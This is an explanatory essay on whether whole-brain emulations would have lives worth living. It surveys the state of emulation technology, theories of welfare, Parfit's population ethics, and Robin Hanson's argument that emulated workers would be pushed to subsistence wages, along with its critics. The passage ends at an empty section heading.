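# Whether brain emulations would have lives worth living

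## What a brain emulation is and what "a life worth living" means

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain's owner would. Neuroscientists use the term "whole brain emulation", science fiction writers prefer "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about how a society of such programs might work, calls them "ems". The person whose brain supplies the data is called the original. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and the most advanced models of the fly leave out much of the animal's biology.

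People argue about the welfare of emulations because their situation would be so odd. An emulation would remember the original person's childhood and keep that person's tastes, but it would live as software that somebody else might own, copy and put to work. Hanson expects a vast population of emulated workers, most of them poor, and thinks they would be glad to be alive. Some critics reply that wanting to live is weak evidence that a life is good, or that competition would gradually remove whatever makes a life good. Optimists think emulations could live far better than humans do, while some philosophers doubt that a program would feel anything.

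### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or say that there isn't one.

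Ideally, researchers start by recording the brain's neurons firing while it is alive. The recordings help set the model's parameters, and researchers can later check the finished model's activity against them. Recording at scale is hard, and the largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of a mouse's brain.

Next, after death, technicians chemically fix the brain to preserve its structure, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image every section, usually with an electron microscope that can resolve single synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). This procedure destroys the brain. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve the same detail, and it keeps molecular labels that electron microscopes mostly miss.

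Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, while human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring map, which can be written as a large table where the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i.

A wiring map does nothing until someone attaches a model of a neuron to every row. The most common choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which obeys

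τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I

where V is the cell's voltage, V₀ its resting level, I the incoming current, R the cell's resistance, and τ the time over which charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold the neuron fires, V resets, and current flows to the cells downstream. More detailed models split each neuron into compartments and track its ion channels. Better ones also let synapses strengthen or weaken with use, which a brain needs in order to learn.

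The last step is to give the brain model a simulated or robotic body, without which it would have no sensory input and no way to act. Events in the environment activate its sensory neurons, its motor neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the model senses.

Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Scientists have had a complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* for decades, but Davy Deng, one of the researchers interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says that they still have not managed to emulate its brain activity. This matters for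 people who arrange to have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival, because they will normally leave no recordings of their neurons at work. Zanichelli and colleagues write that fitting a model from structure alone leaves many of its parameters unconstrained.

### What a program could do that a person cannot

An emulation's life would be strange mostly because, at any instant, the emulation is a set of stored numbers that record its voltages, its synaptic strengths and the state of its virtual body.

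Anyone with access to the numbers can write them to a second machine and start a copy. The copy is identical to the original at first, but the two diverge as their experiences differ. Copying would also take less storage than the size of a brain scan suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, but that a running mouse model built from fairly simple neurons would need only 1 to 2 terabytes, at least half a million times less. At their figure of 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, assuming a human neuron needs no more storage than a mouse's. A faithful emulation might need far more detail.

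An operator could also stop the program and restart it a year later, and the emulation would notice no gap. Its speed would depend on the hardware. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a crude model with 86 billion neurons on a 14,000-GPU supercomputer. The Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time would have taken ten hours. On hardware that ran a hundred times faster than biology, an emulation would live a century in a calendar year.

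Backups would make death less final. If a machine failed, someone could restore the emulation's last saved state, and the emulation would lose whatever had happened since. Someone might also edit an emulation to reduce its pain, remove a memory or increase its appetite for work. Editing is the most speculative of these possibilities for now, because it requires knowing which numbers in the emulation produce which effects. "We don't even have a list of all the circuits in the human brain," says Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, in the McGovern Institute interviews.

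### Where the technology stands in late 2026

The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a map of a female fly's brain into a working model with more than 127,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron identical properties and based the strength of each connection on its synapse count, with a positive sign for excitatory connections and a negative sign for inhibitory ones. They fitted only one number, a global scale for all synapses, so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 Hz drove a feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly on feeding and grooming. That is a striking result for such a simple model, and it suggests that wiring accounts for much of a fly's simpler behaviour.

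This model had no body. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems, a start-up whose team included Shiu, describes connecting the model to a virtual fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory signals from the body to the brain model and motor signals back to the body. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom off imaginary dust, then walks on and eats.

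The company acknowledges that the brain model does only part of this. Separately trained controllers produce the walking. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the body, and the visual input is "decorative", with little effect on behaviour so far. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A real fly reacts differently to sugar just after eating, but the simulated fly cannot register that it has eaten and will not remember the banana. The neurons in Shiu's model also do not fire without input.

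Maps of brains have improved faster than models of them. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest map yet by neuron count, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so modellers can now replace some of the hand-made links between brain and body. Another fly map, published in *Nature* in June, traces the connections between the nervous system and the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that this map challenges the idea of centralised control. If that holds for larger animals, an emulation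 without a good body would lack part of what controls behaviour.

The numbers drop quickly for brains larger than the fly's. The table draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues, but the newest fly map comes from Januszewski and Jain and the human-scale run from Asimov Press.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
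| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Single circuits; vision-guided swimming |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, both sexes | Whole brain, a handful of behaviours |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | All neurons at low speed, with guessed wiring |

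Even in the cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, proofreaders had finished checking only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. The Fudan model has as many neurons as a human brain, but it inferred their connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, so it does not reproduce any person's mind.

The Asimov Press essay estimates that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, whereas the McGovern Institute estimates 10 to 15 years. Both the essay and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predict that a human emulation will take a few decades. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 survey, and by that survey's count fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Automated tracing has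 cut costs quickly, and another large improvement in it would make these dates earlier.

When the male fly map came out, hobbyists posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games, and one Reddit user worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault looked at the code he could find and answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the programs are not conscious. In most of the demonstrations, the wiring hardly mattered because extra training produced the behavior. The worry was premature, but the same worry would be reasonable about a faithful emulation of a person.

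### Three theories of welfare

Alan Jasanoff, another MIT researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, asks what would give such a life "satisfaction or a sense of purpose", and whether it could escape virtual equivalents of suffering. These are questions about welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Welfare is separate from usefulness to others, since an emulated engineer might earn a fortune for its owner and still be miserable.

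In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. They would judge an emulation's life by how it feels to the emulation, so a virtual dinner would be as good for it as a real one if it were equally enjoyable.

Desire theorists hold that welfare is getting what one wants. An emulation's welfare would then depend on whether its wishes come true, including wishes about the world outside the computer, such as that the original person's children prosper. Editing raises a problem, because the theory implies that an operator could make an emulation better off just by changing its wishes to fit its life. Many desire theorists therefore count only the wishes that someone would keep after informed reflection.

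On the remaining view, the objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom. A list theorist would rate an emulated worker's life lower if it had no real friends and no control over its own time, even if it was content.

The theories lead to similar judgments about most human lives, since people tend to want friends and to enjoy having them. They could lead to different judgments about emulations. Suppose someone edits an emulation to love bookkeeping, and it spends a hundred years alone doing nothing else. A hedonist may rate that life very high, while an objective list theorist may rate it very low.

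### The zero level

Each theory also needs a zero level, the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. A life is worth living if its welfare, taken as a whole, is above that level.

Hedonism gives the simplest illustration. If an hour of work feels slightly bad (−1) and an hour of leisure feels good (+2), an emulation that has ten hours of work and six of leisure has a day worth −10 + 12 = +2. With two more hours of work and two fewer of leisure, the day is worth −12 + 8 = −4. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in working conditions could change whether a life is worth living if it was already near the threshold. For an emulation that runs fast, the hours to count are presumably those it experiences rather than hours of clock time.

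It is safer to define the zero level as the point where the good and bad things in a life cancel out than to define it by comparison with never having existed, as some writers do. Someone who never exists has no level of welfare to compare with. It is also hard to say where real lives fall on such a scale. "Barely worth living" might describe a life of hunger, or a comfortable one with a lot of boredom and back pain.

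The phrase "worth living" also covers two separate judgements, whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing. David Benatar, a South African philosopher, insists on this distinction in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), and one can accept it without sharing his view that coming into existence is always a harm. Most people would not think the loss of a limb a reason to end a life, but some would think the certainty of it a reason not to create one. Someone already alive has plans and attachments that death would cut off, while someone who has not been created has none.

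Whether a life is worth continuing depends on what lies ahead, while the worth of the whole life includes what has already happened. A life with −50 behind it and +20 to come is worth continuing, but its total is −30, so a creator who foresaw this should not have started it. A life with +60 behind it and −10 to come was well worth starting but may now be worth ending.

With a human birth, the decisions whether to start a life and whether to continue it come years apart, and different people make them. With a copied emulation, they arise together. The new program starts with an adult's memories and, very likely, an adult's wish to go on living, so whoever starts it immediately creates someone with a stake in continuing. An owner who doesn't want to run an emulation can also pause and store it without deleting it, an option that doesn't exist for humans.

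### Good lives and better worlds

Whether each emulation has a life that is good for it is a different question from whether a world with more such lives is better, but discussions of emulation often move from the first to the second without distinguishing them. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion shows why the two questions differ.

In a thought experiment, world A has 10 billion people, each with a very high welfare of 100, and world Z has 2,000 billion people, each with a welfare of 1, just above zero. Total welfare is 1,000 billion units in A and 2,000 billion in Z, so anyone who ranks worlds by total welfare must call Z better. However good the lives in A are, a large enough Z will always have a higher total. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion because he found it very hard to accept. A population like Z's is only hypothetical for biological humans, but emulations are software that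 anyone can duplicate, so their number would depend on computing power.

Nobody in A or Z has a life that is bad for them, so the answer to whether individual lives are worth living is the same in both worlds. The disagreement is only about how to rank the worlds. Ranking by average welfare favours A, where the average is 100, over Z, where it is 1. But it also has the awkward implication that adding someone with a welfare of 90 to A makes things worse, even if that person is delighted to exist and nobody else loses anything.

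Another proposal, the critical-level view, counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. If that level is 5, world A scores 10 billion × 95, or 950 billion, and Z scores 2,000 billion × (−4), or −8,000 billion. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it also ranks adding 100 people in torment at −100 above adding 10,000 people at +1, because the first counts as a loss of 10,500 and the second as a loss of 40,000. Philosophers have found no ranking that avoids every result of this sort, and some now argue that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

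So someone can consistently believe that all 2,000 billion emulations in Z would have lives worth living and still see no reason to create them. Those who do rank worlds by total welfare have a different problem, because an hour's rest a day might be the difference between lives at +1 and lives at −1, and so between a total of +2,000 billion and −2,000 billion.

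## The case that emulated workers would have lives worth living

Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that competition would push most emulations' pay down to roughly what it costs to run them, and that most of them would be glad to be alive anyway. In his account, wages fall because some people would rather have copies who live on low pay than no copies at all. Those people's copies then fill the jobs, so the emulations living on low pay are the ones who mind poverty least.

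### The contract lawyer and her copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines someone offering to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The lawyer is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to consider its life worth living, by which he means better to have existed than not. For him this depends largely on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any savings it started with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earned enough, the copy could even start in debt for the price of its hardware, repay the loan and still be glad to exist.

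Real lawyers might enjoy the company of their copies and dislike competing with them for work. Hanson summarizes all such feelings in one number per person, the lowest expected income at which that person would make another copy.

In an invented example, clients spend $9 million a day on contract law however cheap lawyers become, so the number of jobs is $9 million divided by the daily wage. Running one emulation costs $40 a day, including electricity, upkeep and repayments on its hardware. Four equally good lawyers have become emulations. Each will make a copy only if it can earn more than a certain amount a day: $300 for Alice, $120 for Bruno, $60 for Clara and $45 for Dev.

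| Daily wage | Jobs | Who would still make copies |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 18,000 | All four |
| $300 | 30,000 | Bruno, Clara, Dev |
| $120 | 75,000 | Clara, Dev |
| $60 | 150,000 | Dev |
| $45 | 200,000 | Nobody |

At a wage of $500, which is what human lawyers earned, all four make copies, and the extra lawyers bring the wage down. At $300 Alice stops, but the other three carry on, so her stopping changes only her share of the market. Dev is the last to stop. By then there are over ten times as many jobs as at the start, and Dev's copies hold most of them, because copies of the other three have left for better-paid trades or are living on savings.

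Suppose Alice made a copy when the wage was $400. She judged that its life would be worth starting, and at $400 she was right by her own standard, but a few months later the copy is competing with Dev at $45. Hanson's lawyer decides based on the income she expects, so Hanson's argument is more convincing for copies made after wages have settled, or by people who expected wages to fall.

The wage falls even if nearly everyone refuses to make copies. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing people, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Training costs add little to the wage. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he gave the wage as the sum of three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of copies trained, and whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations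 competing for the same kind of job. If training Dev cost $2 million and he had 200,000 copies, each copy's share would be $10, or a cent a day over a career of a thousand days.

Since Malthus, people have predicted that population growth would cancel out wage gains, and for two centuries they have mostly been wrong. Hanson's explanation is that parents need decades to raise and train a worker, and economies have lately grown faster than the workforce could. A copy of an emulated lawyer could start work the same day, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories could make hardware. Hanson regards the past few centuries of rising incomes as a "dreamtime", an exception that would end sooner or later even if nobody emulated a brain.

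### How poor they would get

The wage in the example stops at $45 because Dev won't go lower, though the hardware would allow $40. Hanson calls this a values limit, where growth stops because almost no capable emulation thinks more copies are worth making at the going wage. He agrees that a values limit would hold if people's values stayed as they are, since few people whose emulations would be productive are willing to work for bare subsistence.

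Hanson expects values to change. Suppose Emma joins the market and will make copies of herself for any wage above $40. The wage falls to $40, the number of jobs rises to 225,000, and Emma's copies replace Dev's. Even without Emma, a few of Dev's 200,000 copies would drift towards accepting $42, and those few would multiply. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay. Hanson even considers investors using the equivalent of drugs or torture to change an emulation's values, restarting from the same saved state until something works. He says he doesn't advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

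The fall ends at what he calls the subsistence limit, the point at which a lower standard of living would hurt an emulation's work so much that it could no longer afford even that lower standard. If skipping an hour's rest saves $2 in computing but leads to drafting mistakes that cost $5, the hour's rest is part of subsistence.

Hanson doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because selection over many rounds of copying should favour whatever gives a line of copies the highest long-run return on its money. A line can invest in new skills or leisure as well as in more copies. People who copied themselves wildly because they liked the idea would be numerous for a while and then run short of wealth, while people who copied themselves too little would dwindle. Selection would remove "frills", meaning spending that doesn't pay for itself in productivity. A virtual garden that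 costs $4 a day would survive if it improved a lawyer's work by $6, but not if it improved it by only $3, however much she loved it.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities by the time emulations of about a thousand people are competing for jobs and there are about a thousand useful small adjustments to their minds. With hardware at $40 a day, wages could be as high as $160. The difference matters a great deal for welfare because it could determine whether a worker has free time in the evenings.

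The winners would also have to be good at their jobs. In the example all the lawyers are equally productive, but if Clara drafted twice as many contracts a day as Dev, clients would prefer her at $60 to him at $45. So talent can pay for a somewhat better life, at least until someone equally talented is willing to work for less. Hanson thinks most wages would go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions.

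### Why Hanson thinks they would be glad to live

Most of Hanson's welfare claims concern what low pay would mean for someone made of software. Poor people in the past went hungry, got sick and did exhausting work in the cold. A poor emulation need not experience any of this, because hunger and cold would exist for it only if someone put them into its virtual world. Hanson told io9 that spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain itself. So a lawyer on $45 a day might have a beautiful body and live in what looks like a palace, but still have almost nothing to spend on more time off.

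An emulated worker would have little free time. Hanson expects typical emulations to be workaholics who work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. An emulation pays for its hardware even while it rests, so at a steady running speed, one that works eight hours and rests for sixteen costs three times as much per working hour as a short-lived copy that works eight hours and ends. He therefore thinks short-lived copies would do most of the work. Whether ending these copies harms them is a separate question, but if he is right, the typical worker would get little of the virtual leisure he describes, because a copy that exists for one afternoon of contract review has little time to enjoy a virtual palace.

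Retirement would be much cheaper than work, because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. At a thousandth of human speed, the lawyer who cost $40 a day would cost four cents. Her retirement could last as long as the society around her did. But in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview by Fitch, Hanson says he expects emulations would resent slowing down. Slow retirees would be like ghosts, out of touch with events and easy for others to ignore.

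The second group of claims is about who the workers would be. Employers and lenders would select people who like working, so the people working twelve-hour days would be those best suited to them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that typical emulations would be conscientious, agreeable, calm and often married. He adds that productive people are happier, and concludes that the emulated world does well on a utilitarian test, by which he means how many creatures find their lives worth living.

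This is weaker support than the claims about hunger and sickness. People who do well at work today may be happy partly because success brings them money, status and control over their time. An emulation on a subsistence wage would get little money and perhaps little control over its time. Hanson himself expects stiffer competition to bring more punishment on the job. He also told Fitch that large organisations have been selecting for docile, conformist people for centuries and that the trend would probably continue. Docile workers may well be content, but they are also less likely to complain, which makes their contentment harder to check.

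The utilitarian test counts how many creatures approve of their lives, so it also runs into the dispute over Parfit's world Z. Its only evidence is that approval. Hanson treats the choice to make copies as a sign that the chooser prefers many poorer copies to one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of children. Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher of AI, objects that a being can want to exist and still be badly off, and selection for willingness makes his objection more pressing. Dev's copies dominate the market because Dev says yes at $45, which he might do even if his life at $45 were not good.

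### Poverty, slavery and the human past

Readers often compare Hanson's emulated workers to slaves, a comparison he rejects. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he wrote that "having a low wage is just not like being a slave". Most humans who ever lived were poor, he said, but the typical poor person did not live as a slave did. When another reader answered that poor people also have to do work they hate to survive, Hanson replied that most poor people in history had no employer.

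Hanson also argues on economic grounds that slavery would be rare. An owner's profit from a slave is what the slave's work would earn minus the cost of keeping the slave alive. If an emulated lawyer costs $40 a day to run, owning one is worth $460 a day when lawyers earn $500 a day, but only $5 when they earn $45. Hanson told io9 that high wages tempted slavers in the past, so falling wages should remove most of the temptation.

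The arithmetic is right for one slave, but someone who stole one copy of Dev could run a million of them, clear $5 million a day, and probably make more by cutting their rest. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". He expects emulations to guard against theft obsessively. Low wages make slavery less attractive to an ordinary employer, who could hire willing workers for almost the same price, but they do little to discourage thieves, sadists or anyone who wants to extract a secret.

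*The Age of Em* predicts that emulated workers would have some protections that slaves lacked. They would usually have a right to suicide, and those who could veto new copies of themselves would feel that they own their existence. The case depends heavily on these predictions about law and custom, because a worker's decision to stay alive is better evidence about the quality of her life if she could end it painlessly than if her owner would restart her from a backup.

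The comparison with past humans is the most persuasive part of the case. Most people before industry, and nearly all animals that ever existed, lived near subsistence. Someone who thinks a medieval peasant's life was usually worth living, despite toothache and the deaths of children, has to explain why the life of an equally poor emulation without toothache would not be. One possible explanation is that peasants had slack seasons and raised families, while Hanson expects emulated children to be rare and spare time to be scarce. Someone could also deny that peasants' lives were worth living. That is partly an empirical question, and surveys of poor people today can help answer it. But a critic who simply finds subsistence wages horrifying must also take a bleak view of most of human history.

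One participant in *Superintelligence 18* accepted that getting rid of pain and hunger would be a large benefit, but pointed out that it would be a one-off. The participant argued that luxurious surroundings can give only so much pleasure, and that emulations who didn't care for luxury would outcompete those it distracted. Hanson replied that the surroundings would have to be not too distracting, but that luxurious ones can be. His reply is reasonable, but it implies only that comfort survives where it is free and doesn't reduce output. It leaves open what happens to good things that take time, such as friendship.

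### Judging the era from inside

Hanson says repeatedly that he is forecasting this world, not recommending it. He told Fitch that he sees himself as a traveller back from a strange country. He doesn't expect to make anyone love the place, only to persuade people that it may be less bad than they assumed.

Hanson's main advice to readers who dislike this future draws on an analogy with parents who are thinking of disowning a child, which *Superintelligence 18* quotes at length. Such parents might be right, he says, but they should first study the child's life closely and ask whether the value the child has betrayed is really a core one or just an opinion they picked up along the way. Foragers despised the farmers who lived near them, and farmers despised industrial life. Each group would have been tempted to disown its descendants, and most of us are glad it didn't get to decide. So Hanson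 asks readers to find out what emulations would enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of us. If readers still want to disown them after that, he "cannot confidently say you are wrong".

Considering the residents' point of view is a good guard against snap judgements, but it can't settle whether their lives are good, because selection shapes that point of view. Dev's copies may approve of life at $45 a day partly because people who would have disliked it weren't chosen for copying. The children of farmers and factory workers did adapt to their new lives, but nobody picked them out of the whole population for their willingness to put up with those lives.

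In June 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, asked him on the site Econlib to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of emulations as the book describes it, and the same age if humans went extinct within a year. Hanson first said that the book is about facts, so his values should not affect how people judge it. He then rated the three 2, 5 and 4.9, respectively.

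Hanson took the question to be about the value of the entire future, so his scores are not ratings of daily life. He gave a 2 to a history in which humans never develop any AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching the age of emulations, and so having a decent chance of going further, and subtracted only a tenth of a point for human extinction. He could have given the same scores whether he thought a typical emulation's life was barely worth living or very good.

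Caplan himself argued in another Econlib post (2016) that Hanson describes the scenario in lurid language and then wonders why it frightens people, when in plain English it is "very bright". He also thought that employers would choose unusually robot-like people to emulate, so talk of their love lives was silly. If Caplan is right about that, the prospect is less bright on any objective list that includes love. Hanson thinks that emulations would keep all the main human capacities, but that some inclinations, such as towards art, sex or parenting, might weaken. When Fitch raised the worry, Hanson answered that humanity is a wide concept and that selection would emphasise some parts of it over others.

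### Whether a society could keep wages up

All of this assumes that nobody stops the copying. In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to a series of Hanson's blog posts, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, described six ways to avoid subsistence incomes. Dai was writing about humanity's long-run future and mostly about biological people, so some of his suggestions apply to emulations better than others.

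The most direct way to keep wages up is a world government that limits population. In the lawyers' market, a cap of 30,000 would hold the wage at $300. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could do this but doubts that anyone could enforce it. Employers would have a reason to cheat, since one who secretly ran an extra copy of Dev for $45 a day would save $255 a day on the $300 wage. Hanson thinks minimum wages would also take draconian enforcement, and he expects places that enforced them to lose business to places that didn't.

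Dai also suggested that if defence becomes much easier than attack, single countries could limit their own populations and keep everyone else out without a world government. Hanson replied that this might keep the typical income high inside those countries but would not keep the global median high. Suppose one country caps its lawyers at 30,000, who earn $300 each, and another with the same market size lets 200,000 work for $45 each. Across both countries, the median income is $45 and the average is about $78. Dai objected that Hanson was choosing the median because it is easier to predict from theory, when people might care more about the average. To judge whether lives are worth living, we need to know how many people fall on each side of the zero level, which neither figure shows. The first country's protection would benefit its 30,000 well-paid lawyers but would not help the other 200,000.

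Third, Dai argued that a country that spends too much on people and too little on machines will fall behind its rivals, so competition itself might force countries to limit their populations. Hanson told him to learn more growth theory and didn't explain further, at least in that exchange. Another reader guessed Hanson meant that most individuals would spend the income from their machines on reproducing. The comment that now looks most important was a later side remark, which suggested that Dai could still be right if specialised AIs that nobody considers sentient did most of the work.

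Dai's other three suggestions apply less well to emulations. Economic growth might continue without limit, but it would have to outpace copying, which could be very fast. Disease, war or some other disaster might keep the population down, but factories could quickly replace lost emulations, and living under regular disasters would hardly be better. Ideas that compete for people's time and money might distract them from reproducing, as some think careers and entertainment do now. Hanson replied by asking why having children couldn't be a good way to spread an idea. His objection is even stronger for emulations, because a copy starts with every idea its predecessor had.

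Some readers of *Superintelligence 18* worked out a different scheme, in which the law treats everyone copied from one person as a single unit. Each copy family would get a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income, and would have to support its own members. Prudent families could then live comfortably forever, but most people would belong to imprudent ones. If two families each received $40,000 a day, and one kept 100 members on $400 each while the other kept 1,000 on $40 each, over 90% of individuals would be at subsistence even though half the families were doing well. Members would also need some way to leave, and the readers never agreed on who could leave or what would stop a family from abusing or deleting its own members.

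A limit on copying is the only remedy on these lists that clearly works, if someone can enforce it. Hanson's forecast is best read as describing what happens without such a limit, since his book assumes light regulation, which he says is easier to analyse.

### If human-level AI comes first

The main condition of the 1994 essay, given in its title, is that uploads come first. Hanson assumed that writing an intelligent program from scratch would prove harder than copying a brain without understanding it, and he wrote that the era of emulations would end once human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost. *The Age of Em* assumes that AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. Hanson based this on conversations with veteran AI researchers, who typically said that their own subfields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human level in twenty years. At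 that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

That estimate now looks poor. As of December 2026, AI systems do skilled programming and original mathematics, while the best emulation is of a fly and is incomplete. Hanson was slow to give up the premise. When GPT-3, an early large language model, was still new, he guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. In a later essay, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he described AI dominating the next economy, "perhaps" as emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms".

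*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, finds essentially no overlap between forecasts for human-level AI and for human emulation. It estimates that the first human emulation would probably take more than a year even with superintelligent help, because neurons grown for experiments need months to mature and someone would have to scan and test a mouse before risking a person.

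It also estimates that running one emulation in real time would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at current rental prices. The emulation might run at up to five times human speed, which would lower the cost of an hour of its work to as little as $8,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as the person it copied.

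High hardware prices alone wouldn't refute Hanson's argument, which is about a time when hardware is cheap. Competition from AI is a more serious problem for it. The chips that run one emulated lawyer could run between 1,250 and 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, and cheaper chips would lower the cost of both. In the invented market, suppose an AI does a lawyer's daily work for $1. The wage for that work falls to about $1, and no emulation can live on that, since even Emma needs $40. Hanson's mechanism still operates, but the cheapest worker is now the AI, so nobody copies Dev.

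The labour argument could recover if engineers found a way to compress emulations. Some estimates of the computing needed to match the brain's work are about a thousand times lower than the computing needed to simulate its biology in detail. An emulation compressed that far would need about 20 chips and cost $40 an hour, less than the human professional and only a little more than one or two AI instances. The 2026 analysis gives two reasons to doubt that this would be enough: a compressed person would still carry the inefficiencies of a brain that evolved for other purposes, and nobody knows whether compression would preserve someone's memories and character over years. An international halt to AI development could also restore the argument's old premise. The analysis puts the chance of a halt in a world where emulations were also useful at about 1%, based on numbers it describes as very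 rough.

The remaining demand is for particular people. Families might want a dead relative back, and people who had their brains preserved might have set money aside for revival. Hanson suggested in 1994 that such patients could be among the first emulations. Some people also hope that emulations would make AI safer by providing trusted humans who could work at digital speed. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees that a finished emulation would be very helpful but argues that partial progress would mostly give AI developers new ideas. The 2026 analysis also questions the safety benefit, arguing that there is no clear reason to trust an emulation more than a well-tested AI.

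Emulations made for these reasons would face different pressures from Hanson's workers. Nobody would have selected them for accepting low pay or enjoying twelve-hour days, so the part of his case that relies on a love of work would not apply to them, though the part about cheap virtual comfort and freedom from hunger still would. But they would have no wage, so their lives would depend on an endowment, a relative or a government continuing to pay for their hardware. A limit on copying would be easier to enforce in such a world, at least at first. If every emulation needs 20,000 chips, the 100 million projected in the analysis for the end of 2027 could run only 5,000 emulations, and an employer could hardly hide the hardware for even one.

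Hanson still presents the scenario. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, recorded his talk *The Age of EM* (2026) at a meeting in Puerto Rico. But his main interest has moved. Of the twelve posts that Hanson (2026) published on his blog between mid-September and late October, none has emulations in its title, and most are about what he calls cultural drift, the idea that modern societies change their values with too little competition to weed out harmful changes.

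Emulations do appear in that work, now alongside AI. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson applies the wage argument to both. Because people could make digital minds faster than the economy could grow, the minds' wages would quickly fall to subsistence unless regulation prevented it. But his tone is darker than in the book. He writes that digital minds at subsistence could succumb to "poverty, disease, and war" as easily as our ancestors did, though a reader asked whether disease wouldn't be easy to prevent in a virtual world. He also warns that humans might keep digital minds "effectively enslaved" out of hostility and fear that their goals would differ from ours. His earlier argument that slavery would be unprofitable doesn't address this risk, because profit wouldn't be the motive.

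He hasn't concluded from this that digital minds need protecting from the market. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that human-level AI or emulations will arrive before our civilisation declines, and that people will let capitalism shape the culture of AIs more than they let it shape their own. One of the two dangers he names is that people might love AIs too much and give them the same protections from capitalism that humans have.

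## The case that a being can want to live and still be badly off

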